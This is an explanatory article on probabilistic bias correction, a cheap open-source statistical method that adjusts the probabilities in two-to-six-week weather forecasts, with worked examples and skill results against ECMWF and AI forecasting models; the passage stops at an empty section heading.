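# The open-source release of probabilistic bias correction for two-to-six-week weather forecasts, and its use in disaster planning

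## What was released, and what is a forecast two to six weeks ahead?

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) is a machine-learning method for improving weather forecasts two to six weeks ahead. It adjusts the probabilities in an existing weather model's forecast, based on errors in that model's earlier forecasts. Researchers at MIT, Microsoft, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and several other institutions published it in *Nature* in October 2026, and the code is open source.

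Meteorologists call a forecast two to six weeks ahead subseasonal. It falls between the forecast for the next week or so and the seasonal outlook for the next few months, and it usually gives a week's average temperature or total rainfall rather than the weather on a particular day. ECMWF (2026) used cyclones as an example in a news release about its forecasting competition. A seasonal outlook may show a raised chance of cyclones across broad regions of the Indian Ocean, while a subseasonal forecast can narrow the risk to, say, north-west Madagascar and one part of the season. That is more useful to someone deciding where to send supplies.

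### The release

MIT announced the work on 14 October 2026 in a news article, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (Winn, 2026), which names thirteen authors. The lead authors are Hannah Guan, a Harvard undergraduate, and Soukayna Mouatadid, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Toronto. Judah Cohen, a climatologist at MIT, and Lester Mackey, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, have collaborated for more than a decade, and Cohen credits Mackey with the idea of using machine learning to remove forecasting models' errors. The other authors include several more Microsoft researchers, two researchers from ECMWF, Paulo Orenstein of Brazil's Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada (IMPA) and Genevieve Flaspohler of Rhiza Research in Oakland, California.

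Much of this was already public by October. ECMWF's real-time contest began in August 2025, according to *AI Weather Quest*, the web page of MicroEnsemble, the team that entered PBC. The team's forecasts competed from that September. *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, a preprint by Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), described each step of the method in April 2026 and gave the location of the code, a GitHub repository named mouatadid/pbc. The team also presented an abstract titled *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"* at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year, and Mouatadid, Weyn and colleagues (2026) presented another with the same title at the European Geosciences Union's assembly in Vienna in May. Publication in a leading journal in October brought the work attention, but a weather service that follows preprints could have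 started working with the method about six months earlier.

The claim that PBC needs no supercomputer also comes from MIT. *MIT Extends Weather Forecasting Window* (Sinclair, 2026) reprints MIT's statement that the researchers built the model on MIT Engaging, a supercomputing cluster, but that running it does not require one. This applies only to the correction. ECMWF still has to produce the forecast that PBC corrects, which it does by running its simulation of the atmosphere and oceans 101 times a day on its own supercomputer.

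### One place and one week

On 29 November 2026, ECMWF ran AIFS-SUBS, its new AI model for the subseasonal range, to forecast the weather for Christmas week, 21 to 28 December. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, reports that the forecast leaned towards a mild week in most of Europe, about 1 °C above normal, with somewhat wetter conditions than usual. Snell adds that forecasts this far ahead are highly uncertain and that the map shows "a shift in likelihood relative to climatology, rather than a precise forecast."

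A forecaster might want to know how likely an unusually warm Christmas week is in the square of that map around Paris. The example below uses invented forecast probabilities but follows the procedure that Guan and colleagues use.

To define "unusually warm", Guan and colleagues first divide the globe into cells of 1.5 degrees, each roughly 170 by 110 kilometres near Paris. For a week starting on 21 December, they look up a cell's average temperature in the weeks that started on that date, and two and four days to either side of it, in each of the past 20 years, which gives 100 weeks. The climatology is this record of past conditions at a given place and time of year. They sort the 100 weeks from coldest to warmest and divide them into five groups of twenty, which gives five equally likely temperature ranges, or quintiles. Even without a model, a forecaster can give the coming week a 20% chance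 of landing in each.

Weather stations do not cover the globe evenly, so the past temperatures come from a reanalysis, which combines observations with a weather model to reconstruct past weather on a regular grid. Guan and colleagues use one called ERA5, which goes back to 1979. They also treat ERA5 as the truth, so once Christmas week is over, they use it to look up which quintile the week's temperature fell into.

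A single run of a weather model gives one temperature for the week and no measure of how uncertain it is. ECMWF therefore runs its model many times from slightly different starting points, and the collection of runs is called an ensemble. Suppose 45 of the 101 runs put the Paris cell in the warmest quintile. Without correction, the ensemble gives that outcome a probability of about 45%, compared with 20% from climatology.

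But the model may run warm around Paris in December. To check, ECMWF also produces hindcasts by running today's model for the same time of year in each of the past 20 years, as if those weeks had not yet happened. If 30% of the hindcast runs land in the warmest quintile, when by definition only 20% of the real weeks did, the model has a systematic bias, an error that it repeats in the same place and season. Some of the 45% then probably reflects that bias and not conditions this particular Christmas. PBC learns such biases separately for each place, time of year and quintile boundary. ECMWF already makes a simpler correction by comparing each new run with the quintiles of the hindcasts instead of those of the observed past. The resulting forecasts, called "debiased ECMWF", are the fairest comparison for PBC because they start from the same model runs.

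Forecast biases can be large. For 2018 to 2021, the US government's Climate Forecast System predicted temperatures across the contiguous United States that were 1.2 °C too low on average, with a marked cold bias over the eastern half of the country. It also predicted too much rain over the northern half (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, 2022).

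A single week's weather cannot show whether a forecast was good. If a forecast gives the warmest fifth a 35% chance, the week should still fall in one of the other four fifths about two times in three. Meteorologists therefore score hundreds of forecasts together and compare their total error with that of climatology, a forecast based only on how often each outcome occurred in past years. On the scale that Guan and colleagues use, skill is the fraction of climatology's error that the forecast removes, so a skill of 0.05 means 5% less error. A perfect forecast scores one, a forecast no better than climatology scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

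In Guan and colleagues' tests over 2016 to 2024, debiased ECMWF forecasts already had positive skill for temperature and sea-level pressure, and PBC raised it. These results do not support Winn's claim in the publicity that the method makes it possible to beat climatological averages "for the first time" in this range, or Cohen's similar claim in the passages that Sinclair reprints. The claim is closer to the truth for rainfall, where debiased ECMWF scored close to zero, and for ECMWF's uncorrected temperature and pressure forecasts, which scored below climatology. The tests cover week 3 (days 19 to 25) and week 4 (days 26 to 32), but not weeks 5 and 6.

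### Why forecasts weaken after two weeks

A weather model starts with the best available estimate of today's atmosphere and calculates its state a short time later. It repeats the calculation from each new state to forecast weeks ahead, and two problems arise in this process.

One difficulty is chaos. In the early 1960s, Edward Lorenz, a mathematician and meteorologist at MIT, described how tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they produce completely different weather. No instrument is perfect and no network measures the whole atmosphere at once, so a forecast always starts from conditions that differ from the real ones, however good the model is. In Microsoft's *Predicting the 'holy grail' of climate forecasting*, Mackey says that even a small discrepancy at the start leads to highly inaccurate predictions after 14 days.

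The other is the model's imperfection. Each step forward adds a small error, and these errors compound over several weeks. Rainfall forecasts are affected most because rainfall depends on processes inside clouds that scientists only partly understand, and it varies over distances much smaller than a model's grid cells. Snell notes that ECMWF built AIFS-SUBS to advance in steps of 24 hours instead of six, partly so that errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

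PBC can work because chaos scatters the runs of an ensemble in different directions, while a flaw in the model tends to push them all the same way. Past forecasts don't help correct the scatter, but they help a good deal in correcting a push that recurs every December.

Removing bias still helps little unless something about the fourth week is predictable. Forecasts for the next few days draw on the current state of the atmosphere, and seasonal outlooks draw on slow influences from outside it, above all ocean temperatures. In between, the atmosphere's current state is mostly no longer useful and the slow influences are still weak, so meteorologists have long called this range a "predictability desert". Some large, slow patterns do carry information several weeks ahead, which makes Cohen's comparison of most forecasting in this range to rolling dice in a casino a little too bleak.

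The Madden-Julian Oscillation is the best known of them. It is a large area of cloud and rain that travels eastwards around the tropics over a month or two and disturbs the weather far beyond them. A model that tracks it well has some basis for a forecast in week 3 or 4. Snell shows a 30-day forecast from January 2010 in which the oscillation faded too early in ECMWF's physics-based model, while AIFS-SUBS maintained it and followed its observed path more closely. Errors like that early fading reduce forecast skill weeks later and thousands of kilometres away.

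Sudden stratospheric warmings are another source. In some winters, the strong westerly winds that circle the pole in the stratosphere break down within days as the air there warms rapidly, which affects surface weather over the following weeks. One such warming occurred on 10 November 2026, and Snell reports that 45 members of the AIFS-SUBS ensemble predicted it 17 days in advance.

Conditions in the ocean and on land can also help forecasters predict the weather weeks ahead. El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, shifts the odds of warm, cold, wet and dry weather across much of the world. Unusually wet or dry soil and unusual amounts of sea ice can influence the air above them for weeks.

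Warmings and strong episodes of the Madden-Julian Oscillation happen only a few times a year, so forecasters have little to go on in most weeks and skill at this range is uneven. They call the better periods "windows of opportunity". To try to identify these periods in advance for an earlier correction method, Mouatadid and colleagues examined which conditions observable on the day of the forecast best explained when the method improved ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for weeks 3 and 4. The important conditions included large-scale pressure patterns over the Northern Hemisphere, the phase of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, the state of the stratosphere and the extent of sea ice. Meteorologists would have named much the same conditions on physical grounds, which is some reassurance that the gains are not a statistical accident.

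Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, writes that the new method "challenges 50 years of chaos theory". Cohen somewhat encouraged this reading when he told MIT's news office that he had never completely believed in Lorenz's two-week limit on forecasts.

PBC is compatible with Lorenz's limit, which concerns the weather at a particular time, such as whether the state of the atmosphere in late November can tell us if it will rain in Paris on 23 December. PBC instead gives the odds that the average of a whole week will fall into each of five broad ranges. Averaging over seven days removes the exact timing of each passing front, which chaos makes unpredictable, and giving odds allows for the remaining uncertainty. Guan and colleagues write that beyond two weeks small initial differences can lead to dramatically different outcomes, and they give this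 as the reason to forecast probabilities rather than single values. Cohen's argument is also compatible with the limit. He says that the atmosphere keeps returning to certain patterns, and that once one has set in, the next becomes easier to guess.

### From the Rodeo to PBC

The collaboration behind PBC grew out of the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, a yearlong contest that was under way in early 2018. Its sponsors were the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states. Every two weeks, each team had to predict temperature and rainfall in the western United States for weeks 3 and 4 and weeks 5 and 6. Cohen brought the idea of entering to Mackey, and Orenstein, then a graduate student, was on the team. They came first for temperature in weeks 3 and 4 and second for rainfall in weeks 5 and 6. The day before one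 deadline, they found that their data had vanished from its usual place. The organisers sent a new link but refused an extension, so the team lost 12 hours and submitted a forecast that Mackey recalls "wasn't very good".

Their Rodeo system was mostly statistical. One part selected the most useful predictors from measurements going back as far as 1948, and the other searched for past dates whose recent weather resembled the present. Each beat a debiased version of the US government's model. Microsoft's *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, the team's account of its own work, reports that combining both parts with the government's model improved on that model's skill by 40 to 50% for temperature and by 129 to 169% for rainfall over 2011 to 2018. The physical and statistical methods evidently had different strengths, so the team switched from competing with the physical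 models to correcting them.

That led to adaptive bias correction, which Mouatadid and colleagues posted in 2022 and published in *Nature Communications* as *Adaptive bias correction for improved subseasonal forecasting* (2023). It learns from past forecasts and observations how far to shift a new forecast for a given place and date. Applied to ECMWF's model over the contiguous United States, it raised skill by 60 to 90% for temperature and by 40 to 69% for rainfall. The starting values were low (0.11 to 0.25, on a different scale from the one used for PBC), so skill after correction was still only modest. Some bias also remained. ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the south-east were about 8 millimetres too dry before correction and about 6 after. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that the climate of some regions may have shifted recently, in which case errors learned from past years would no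 longer quite fit. Any correction that learns from past data, including PBC, carries the same risk.

Adaptive bias correction also had a more basic limitation. It corrected a single value, the best guess for the temperature or rainfall, but the useful part of a forecast at this range is the odds. Mouatadid and colleagues worked around this by applying the learned correction to every run in the ensemble and then counting the runs as before, though they wrote that a method designed for probabilities from the start would be better. PBC works directly on the probability of each quintile, so it can correct an ensemble whose runs cluster too tightly as well as one that is too warm. PBC was also tested on the whole globe, while the earlier work covered only the United States.

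## How does the correction work, and why is it cheap to compute?

PBC turns an ensemble into probabilities, corrects them in two separate ways, known as Debias++ and Persistence++, and averages the two results. Winn describes it as a machine-learning model, but it learns from data only by taking averages and fitting linear regressions. It contains no atmospheric simulation or neural network. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their April preprint, gives the full procedure.

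### From an ensemble to four probabilities

Four thresholds separate the five quintiles. For rainfall, a week below threshold 1 belongs to the driest fifth of past weeks, and a week above threshold 4 belongs to the wettest. PBC works with the probability that the coming week will fall below each threshold, which statisticians call a cumulative probability. Before any correction, this is only a count:

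F(k) = number of runs below threshold k ÷ number of runs

If 71 of ECMWF's 101 runs have less rain than threshold 4, F(4) is about 0.70, and the chance of rainfall in the wettest fifth is the remaining 30%. Climatology gives 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 at the four thresholds.

Once the week is over, the outcome takes the same form. O(k) is 1 if the week fell below threshold k and 0 otherwise, so a week in the second-wettest fifth becomes 0, 0, 0, 1. This notation preserves the order of the categories. If the week turns out to be in the wettest fifth, a forecaster who was certain of the second-wettest fifth was wrong at one threshold, while one who was certain of the driest was wrong at all four. RPSS, the skill score for quintile forecasts, adds up the squared gaps between F(k) and O(k), so it penalises the second forecaster more.

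PBC needs nothing from the weather model except these probabilities and a record of similar ones from the past. Mouatadid and colleagues therefore call it "model-agnostic" in their Vienna abstract. Guan and colleagues applied it to ECMWF's physics-based model, to AIFS-SUBS and to PoET, a neural network that corrects the individual members of the ECMWF ensemble. They also changed the number of categories for extreme weather, using twentieths instead of fifths.

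### Debias++

The simpler correction compares what the model forecast on average in the past with what happened on average. It subtracts the difference from the new forecast, separately for each cell and threshold:

D(k) = F(k) − [average past F(k) − average past O(k)]

In an example with invented numbers, the ensemble gives a probability of 0.70 that one cell's rainfall for the week will stay below threshold 4. Over the past 20 years, the model's forecasts for the same time of year gave an average probability of 0.75, but rainfall stayed below the threshold in 80% of those weeks. The model has therefore overestimated the chance of the wettest fifth by an average of five percentage points. Debias++ corrects the new forecast to 0.70 − (0.75 − 0.80) = 0.75, which lowers the chance of the wettest fifth from 30% to 25%. It sets any result below zero to zero and any result above one to one.

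Debias++ counts a past week as being from "the same time of year" if it started within 14, 28 or 35 days of the target's calendar date. A narrow window suits a bias that changes quickly with the season, for example around the start of a rainy season. A wide window includes more weeks, so a few unusual storms affect the average less. For each new forecast, Debias++ uses the window that would have given the smallest error over the previous three years. It can also average forecasts issued on several successive days, but all three settings Guan and colleagues tried use a single day's forecast, so this option has no effect on their results.

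Debiased ECMWF, by contrast, calculates its thresholds from hindcasts alone. In Guan and colleagues' reproduction, it pools nine neighbouring hindcast sets, each with 11 runs for each of 20 years, which gives 1,980 simulated weeks for each cell. The method assumes that a week in the wettest fifth of the model's climate corresponds to a week in the wettest fifth of the real one. Debias++ keeps the observed thresholds and measures how far the model's probabilities were from the outcomes.

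Using outcomes also lets Debias++ adjust for a changing climate. The thresholds for any week come from the 20 years before it, so in a warming region more than a fifth of recent weeks will be warmer than threshold 4. If only 74% of recent weeks stayed below it, Debias++ corrects towards 0.74 rather than the nominal 0.80.

Its weakness is that it moves every forecast for a given cell, season and threshold by the same amount. If the model gives 0.60 one year and 0.90 the next, the corrected forecasts are still 0.30 apart (unless one reaches zero or one), even if the model's year-to-year swings have always been much larger than the evidence justified.

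### Persistence++

Meteorologists use "persistence" for the tendency of weather to stay as it is. Persistence++ combines the model's forecast with recent weather and with the climatology. It does this with a separate linear regression for each cell and each threshold:

P(k) = b₀ + b₁ × C(k) + b₂ × R₁(k) + b₃ × R₂(k) + b₄ × F(k)

F(k) is again the model's forecast. C(k) is the share of the previous 20 years in which the week with the same starting date fell below its threshold. R₁(k) and R₂(k) record whether two recent weeks in the same cell fell below theirs, as one or zero. The first of these is the last full week before the forecast is issued. For a week-3 forecast, which starts on day 19, the two recent weeks begin 25 and 43 days before the target week. (Anyone rewriting the method from the preprint should take these lags from its algorithm. Its running text has plus signs where the algorithm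 has minus signs, and the first lag would then point to a week that has not happened yet.)

The regression learns the five coefficients, the b's, from past weeks by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between P(k) and the outcomes O(k). Because the outcomes are ones and zeros, their average is a frequency, so the fitted value can serve as a probability. RPSS uses the same squared differences, so each regression directly reduces the error used to score the forecast.

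Suppose that in the rainfall example the regression has learned the coefficients 0.11, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.60. Threshold 4 has its usual climatology of 0.80. Last week was in the wettest fifth, so R₁ is 0, and the earlier week was not, so R₂ is 1. Then:

P(4) = 0.11 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.71

That is a 29% chance of the wettest fifth. If last week had been drier, P(4) would have been 0.79 and the chance 21%, so most of the added risk in this example comes from last week's rain.

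Unlike Debias++, Persistence++ can reduce the weight of the model's forecast by giving it a low coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.60, a ten-point change in the ensemble's probability moves the corrected probability by only six points. Where the runs cluster too tightly and the model is overconfident, the regression produces a low coefficient, which makes extreme forecasts more moderate. Where the model's forecasts have had no relation to the outcomes, the coefficient is close to zero, and the corrected forecast is roughly climatology adjusted for recent weather.

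The training data probably make Persistence++ give the current forecast slightly too little weight. An ECMWF hindcast has only 11 runs, so its probabilities move in steps of about nine percentage points, and much of their variation is chance. A regression gives less weight to a noisier input, so a weight learned from hindcasts tends to be too low for today's 101-run forecast. Debias++ does not have this problem because it uses an average, in which random noise largely cancels.

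The two corrections sometimes start from different probabilities. Debias++ always counts runs against the observed thresholds. Persistence++ does the same for ECMWF's rainfall forecasts and all PoET forecasts, but it counts ECMWF's temperature and pressure forecasts against the model's own thresholds. For those, it in effect starts from debiased ECMWF forecasts and improves on them.

Persistence++ shares its name and much of its form with one part of adaptive bias correction. In that part, Mouatadid and colleagues fitted a regression for each cell to the temperature or rainfall itself.

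### Restoring valid probabilities

Both corrections treat each threshold separately, so either one can produce inconsistent probabilities. For example, one might give a probability of 0.65 that rainfall will stay below threshold 3 and 0.55 that it will stay below threshold 4. Rainfall below threshold 3 is also below threshold 4, so the second probability must be at least as large as the first. Subtracting the first from the second would give the second-wettest fifth a probability of -0.10.

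Guan and colleagues repair such cases with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of probabilities that never decreases from one threshold to the next. Here it replaces both values with their average, 0.60. They state that this step is guaranteed to improve the score whatever the weather turns out to be. It is unusual to be able to promise that about a change to a forecast, but the numbers bear it out:

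| Where the week falls | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 0.325 | 0.320 |
| Between thresholds 3 and 4 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Above both thresholds | 0.725 | 0.720 |

The four probabilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. The valid forecasts, whose values never decrease, form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Isotonic regression moves an invalid forecast x to the nearest valid point, p. Because the region is convex and p is the nearest point in it, the lines from p to x and from p to any other valid point meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. So p is closer than x to every valid forecast.

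The actual outcome is always one of those valid points. Written as zeros and ones, it can be 0, 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1, 1, but it can never go back from one to zero. If o is the outcome, then:

(distance from x to o)² ≥ (distance from p to o)² + (distance from x to p)²

The left-hand side is the error before the repair, and the first term on the right is the error after it. The repair therefore reduces the error by at least the square of the distance it moves the forecast. A forecast that was already valid is unchanged.

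Guan and colleagues found that this step, which they call projection, barely changed the skill of the forecasts because Debias++ and Persistence++ nearly always produce valid probabilities without it. The step ensures that a weather service never publishes a negative probability.

### Averaging the two corrections

PBC's final forecast is the plain average of the two repaired corrections, with no further weights to learn. At threshold 4, Debias++ gave 0.75 and Persistence++ gave 0.71, so PBC gives 0.73. The chance of the wettest fifth is 27%, compared with 30% from the ensemble and the usual 20%. With more invented numbers, the whole forecast might look like this:

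| Probability of staying below | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Average past forecast | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Average past outcome | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Debias++ | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Persistence++ | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| PBC | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

This model rarely predicts weeks that are dry enough, so its largest errors are at the dry end. PBC raises the chance of the driest fifth from 10% to 17% but lowers the chance of the wettest fifth by only three percentage points, so the corrected forecast still leans wet.

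Averaging two forecasts helps because the squared error of the average equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. The average therefore never has a larger squared error than you would expect from picking one of the two at random, and it helps most when the forecasts disagree. It can still do worse than the better forecast, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

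Guan and colleagues tested Debias++ and Persistence++ separately on ECMWF's forecasts for 2016 to 2024, using three weather variables at two lead times. Each correction significantly improved on the raw forecasts in all six cases. Compared with debiased ECMWF forecasts, Persistence++ was significantly better in every case except week-4 pressure, while Debias++ gave smaller gains. Most of PBC's advantage over ECMWF's own correction therefore comes from the regressions in Persistence++. Averaging the two corrections improved the forecasts most consistently across the six cases.

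In tests on PoET's forecasts for 2024, Debias++ improved the forecasts in every case, even though a large neural network had already corrected them. PoET adjusts the temperature or rainfall in each run, and Guan and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that correcting the probabilities directly is also worthwhile. Persistence++ gave the larger gain for rainfall, which they attribute to its use of recent observations. The test does not isolate that cause, because the regression also rescales the forecast and adds the climatology.

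### The size of the calculation

The grid in ECMWF's instructions for entrants to its forecasting competition runs from pole to pole in steps of 1.5 degrees, which gives 121 rows. The same spacing gives 240 columns around the globe. With four thresholds per cell and five coefficients per threshold, Persistence++ has

121 × 240 × 4 × 5 = 580,800

fitted numbers for each variable and lead time. Debias++ adds one average for each cell and threshold. The version of PoET that Guan and colleagues used has about 27 million parameters.

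That comparison somewhat favors PBC, because one PoET network can handle several variables and all lead times. The fairer figure for PBC is its total over three variables and two lead times, about 3.5 million parameters, which is still only about an eighth of PoET's size. The larger difference is in how the two methods fit their parameters. A neural network's parameters all depend on one another, so a computer has to adjust them together, a little at a time, over many passes through the data. PBC's 116,160 regressions for each variable and lead time are independent, so a computer can solve them in any order or all at once. Each has five unknowns and an exact solution that takes a single step.

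A user can also compute the correction for only the grid cells they need. A country the size of Kenya covers about 20 cells of this grid, so correcting its rainfall forecast for one lead time takes around 400 coefficients.

PBC is this small because it ignores most of the available information. A PBC regression for rainfall in one cell uses only that cell's rainfall. PoET uses every weather variable in the forecast database, 36 fixed maps of features such as terrain, soil and vegetation, data from neighbouring cells, and comparisons between the ensemble's runs. If the weather model places a rain belt one cell too far north this week, PoET may be able to recognise the pattern and adjust it, while PBC can correct only errors that have been typical of that cell.

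Having few coefficients also protects against fitting noise. Each regression learns five coefficients from about 2,000 past weeks, taken from hindcasts for two start dates a week over 20 years. Those weeks overlap and resemble their neighbours, so they contain less information than 2,000 independent weeks would, but a network with millions of parameters has to learn from the same limited record. Guan and colleagues trained PoET on hindcasts for 2004 to 2022 and kept 2023 to check the result.

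### Retraining every day

Guan and colleagues retrain PBC for each day they issue a forecast. They can do this because a linear regression can be updated without reprocessing all the past data. For each cell and threshold, the computer only needs to store running totals of each of the five inputs multiplied by itself, by the other inputs and by the outcome, which comes to 20 numbers. When a new week's weather is known, the computer adds that week to the totals and again solves five equations in five unknowns.

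Daily retraining also makes the tests more realistic. To forecast a date in 2016, PBC trained only on forecasts and observations available on the day of issue, whereas a correction fitted once to the whole period would have benefited from data on later weather.

If a region's climate or a weather model's behaviour shifts abruptly, PBC will still take years to adjust from new observations alone, because one more week of data hardly changes coefficients already based on 2,000 weeks. PBC can adapt faster to an upgraded weather model if the forecasting centre produces new hindcasts with it, because PBC can then learn the new model's errors from 20 years of examples at once. Guan and colleagues expect PBC to benefit from better models in this way.

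### Errors that PBC cannot correct

PBC can correct errors that repeat, but it cannot add a signal that its inputs lack. Its inputs include the model's forecast, recent observations and the climatology, so they can contain slightly more information than the ensemble has about how wet the past few weeks have been in a particular cell. They contain no direct information about conditions elsewhere. If the Madden-Julian Oscillation is about to bring rain to California, PBC can account for that in its California forecast only through the weather model's forecast.

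The oscillation illustrates which errors can be corrected. Suppose a model always weakens it by half, and therefore also halves its effects on distant rainfall. The predicted changes in rainfall still have the right sign, so Persistence++ can learn a coefficient above one and restore some of the lost strength. If the model instead loses the oscillation entirely after ten days, its week-3 forecasts contain no trace of it for a coefficient to amplify.

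Errors that depend on circumstances are also hard to correct. A model might be too wet in a region during El Niño and equally too dry in the opposite phase, when the tropical Pacific is unusually cool. A forecaster who knew the state of the Pacific could correct both errors. But over 20 years they average out to almost nothing, so Debias++ would barely change the forecast. Persistence++ could correct them only to the extent that rainfall in the past weeks revealed the phase. Adding the state of the Pacific as an input would require one more coefficient per regression, though every added input also increases the risk of fitting noise.

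Guan and colleagues present PBC as a tool for processing forecasts after a model has made them, not as a replacement for improving the models. Its forecasts can be only as informative as the ensemble and the few observations behind them, which often contain little information about rainfall in week 4.

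## How much better are the corrected forecasts?

In tests on nine years of past forecasts, PBC raised the skill of debiased ECMWF by 26 to 37% for temperature and by 16 to 32% for sea-level pressure. It also gave rainfall forecasts some skill, whereas debiased ECMWF had almost none. The starting skill was low, so even the larger percentage gains are small reductions in error. A system built on PBC won the first two seasons of a live international competition.

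### Scoring one forecast twice

These figures use the ranked probability skill score, or RPSS. A forecast's error is the sum of the squared gaps between F(k) and O(k) at the four thresholds, and the score compares it with climatology's:

RPSS = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ climatology's error)

Take a temperature forecast with cumulative probabilities of 0.15, 0.33, 0.53 and 0.73. It leans warm, with a 27% chance of the warmest fifth and a 15% chance of the coldest. If the week lands in the warmest fifth, it stayed below none of the thresholds, so every O(k) is zero:

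Forecast's error = 0.15² + 0.33² + 0.53² + 0.73² = 0.945

Climatology's error = 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.60² + 0.80² = 1.200

RPSS = 1 − 0.945 ÷ 1.200 = +0.21

If the week falls in the coldest fifth instead, every O(k) is 1. The forecast's error is then 1.465, climatology's is still 1.200, and the score is −0.22.

Suppose a forecaster issues this forecast many times, and the outcomes fall in each of the five ranges exactly as often as predicted. The skill over all those weeks is only about 0.02. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they are so close to climatology's that they remove little of its error.

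Meteorologists call a forecast reliable if events that it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. By the same arithmetic, the cumulative probabilities of a reliable forecast with a skill of 0.02 typically differ from climatology's by about 6 percentage points. A skill of 0.05 corresponds to about 10 points, 0.10 to about 14 and 0.20 to about 20.

Guan and colleagues score a whole set of forecasts by adding up the errors over all weeks and grid cells before dividing. They weight each cell by its area, because cells shrink towards the poles. They score temperature and rainfall over land only, and pressure over the whole globe. For rainfall, they also leave out cells where at least four-fifths of past weeks had no rain.

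### Nine years of ECMWF forecasts

The main test covers 939 weeks between 2016 and 2024, each forecast at two lead times, weeks 3 and 4. The table shows the results of this test and of two smaller tests on AI models. Ranges in the table span the results for the two lead times.

| Forecast that PBC has to beat | Test period | Variable | Its skill | Gain with PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased ECMWF | 2016–2024 | Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% |
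| Debiased ECMWF | 2016–2024 | Pressure | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% |
| Debiased ECMWF | 2016–2024 | Rainfall | Near zero | Rises to about 0.07 |
| AIFS-SUBS | 2025 | Average of all three | 0.03 | About 100% |
| PoET | 2024 | Temperature | 0.16–0.19 | 5–7% |
| PoET | 2024 | Pressure | 0.08–0.10 | 15–23% |
| PoET | 2024 | Rainfall | 0.03–0.04 | 68–98% |

For temperature, PBC scores between 0.02 and 0.04 higher than debiased ECMWF. Debiased ECMWF removes 7 to 10% of climatology's error, and PBC removes roughly 9 to 14%. That is a real improvement for a correction that takes little computing, but most of the error remains.

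Rainfall forecasts improved the most. PBC tripled the skill of ECMWF's raw forecasts, from 0.023 to about 0.07. ECMWF's own correction, which helps a great deal with temperature and pressure, reduced the skill for rainfall to almost zero, so its debiased rainfall forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 were about as good as forecasts based on past frequencies.

The improvement was also widespread. PBC beat debiased ECMWF in 98% of grid cells for rainfall, 91 to 92% for temperature and 89 to 91% for pressure, and its global scores were higher in every season. These percentages do not measure how large the gains were, but they show that the global result did not come from just a few favourable regions.

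PBC's advantage over ECMWF's forecasts may be a little smaller today than it was in the test, because most of the test forecasts came from a smaller ensemble. ECMWF used 51 runs until June 2023 and has used 101 since. Estimating probabilities from a limited number of runs adds noise, which lowers the score. A forecast based on 51 past weeks picked at random would score about −0.02 rather than zero, and one based on 101 weeks would score about −0.01. The larger ensemble therefore leaves less of this noise for PBC's regressions to dampen.

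Climate change also affects the skill scores, because the thresholds come from the previous 20 years. In a region that has warmed enough to make the warm-leaning probabilities above correct on average, a forecaster could repeat them every week and achieve a skill of about 0.02 without any weather model. Some of the skill for temperature, both before and after correction, therefore comes from the warming trend rather than from predicting a particular week's weather. Sea-level pressure has much less of a trend, so its smaller gains are clearer evidence that PBC improves forecasts of the weather itself.

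### Tests on AI models

The claim that PBC doubled forecast skill comes from a test on AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model for two-to-six-week forecasts. Guan and colleagues ran the model for 179 dates in 2025, a year outside its training data, and averaged its skill over three variables and two lead times. PBC raised that average from 0.03 to about 0.06. The comparison is fair because AIFS-SUBS had already received the standard correction based on its own hindcasts.

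PBC also raised PoET's skill for every variable, but the percentage gains alone are misleading. Rainfall skill rose by up to 98%, but only to between 0.05 and 0.08. PoET followed by PBC was still far better at forecasting temperature than rainfall, because the 5 to 7% gain for temperature was added to the highest skill in the table.

The table is reliable only for comparing skill before and after PBC within each row, not for ranking systems across rows from different years. PoET's temperature skill in 2024 was about twice that of debiased ECMWF over 2016 to 2024, but 2024 was exceptionally warm, which probably helped any forecast that tended to predict warm temperatures. Conditions in the tropical Pacific also affect skill. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) notes particularly strong skill among competition entries during the current episode of the El Niño cycle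 and recent heatwaves.

Guan and colleagues also compared PBC-corrected ECMWF forecasts with FuXi-S2S, a deep-learning model from China that outperformed ECMWF's ensemble in this range when its developers published it in 2024. Over 2017 to 2021, the corrected ECMWF forecasts were better than FuXi-S2S in 99 to 100% of grid cells for temperature, 97 to 99% for rainfall and 96 to 100% for pressure. The two systems issued forecasts on different days, so the weeks compared are not identical. That should make little difference over five years and more than 500 forecasts from each system.

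The result shows that correcting an existing model's probabilities can improve forecasts more than building a new model. It does not show that a physics-based model is a better starting point than an AI model, because FuXi-S2S had only the standard correction in this comparison and might well improve with PBC too.

### The AI Weather Quest

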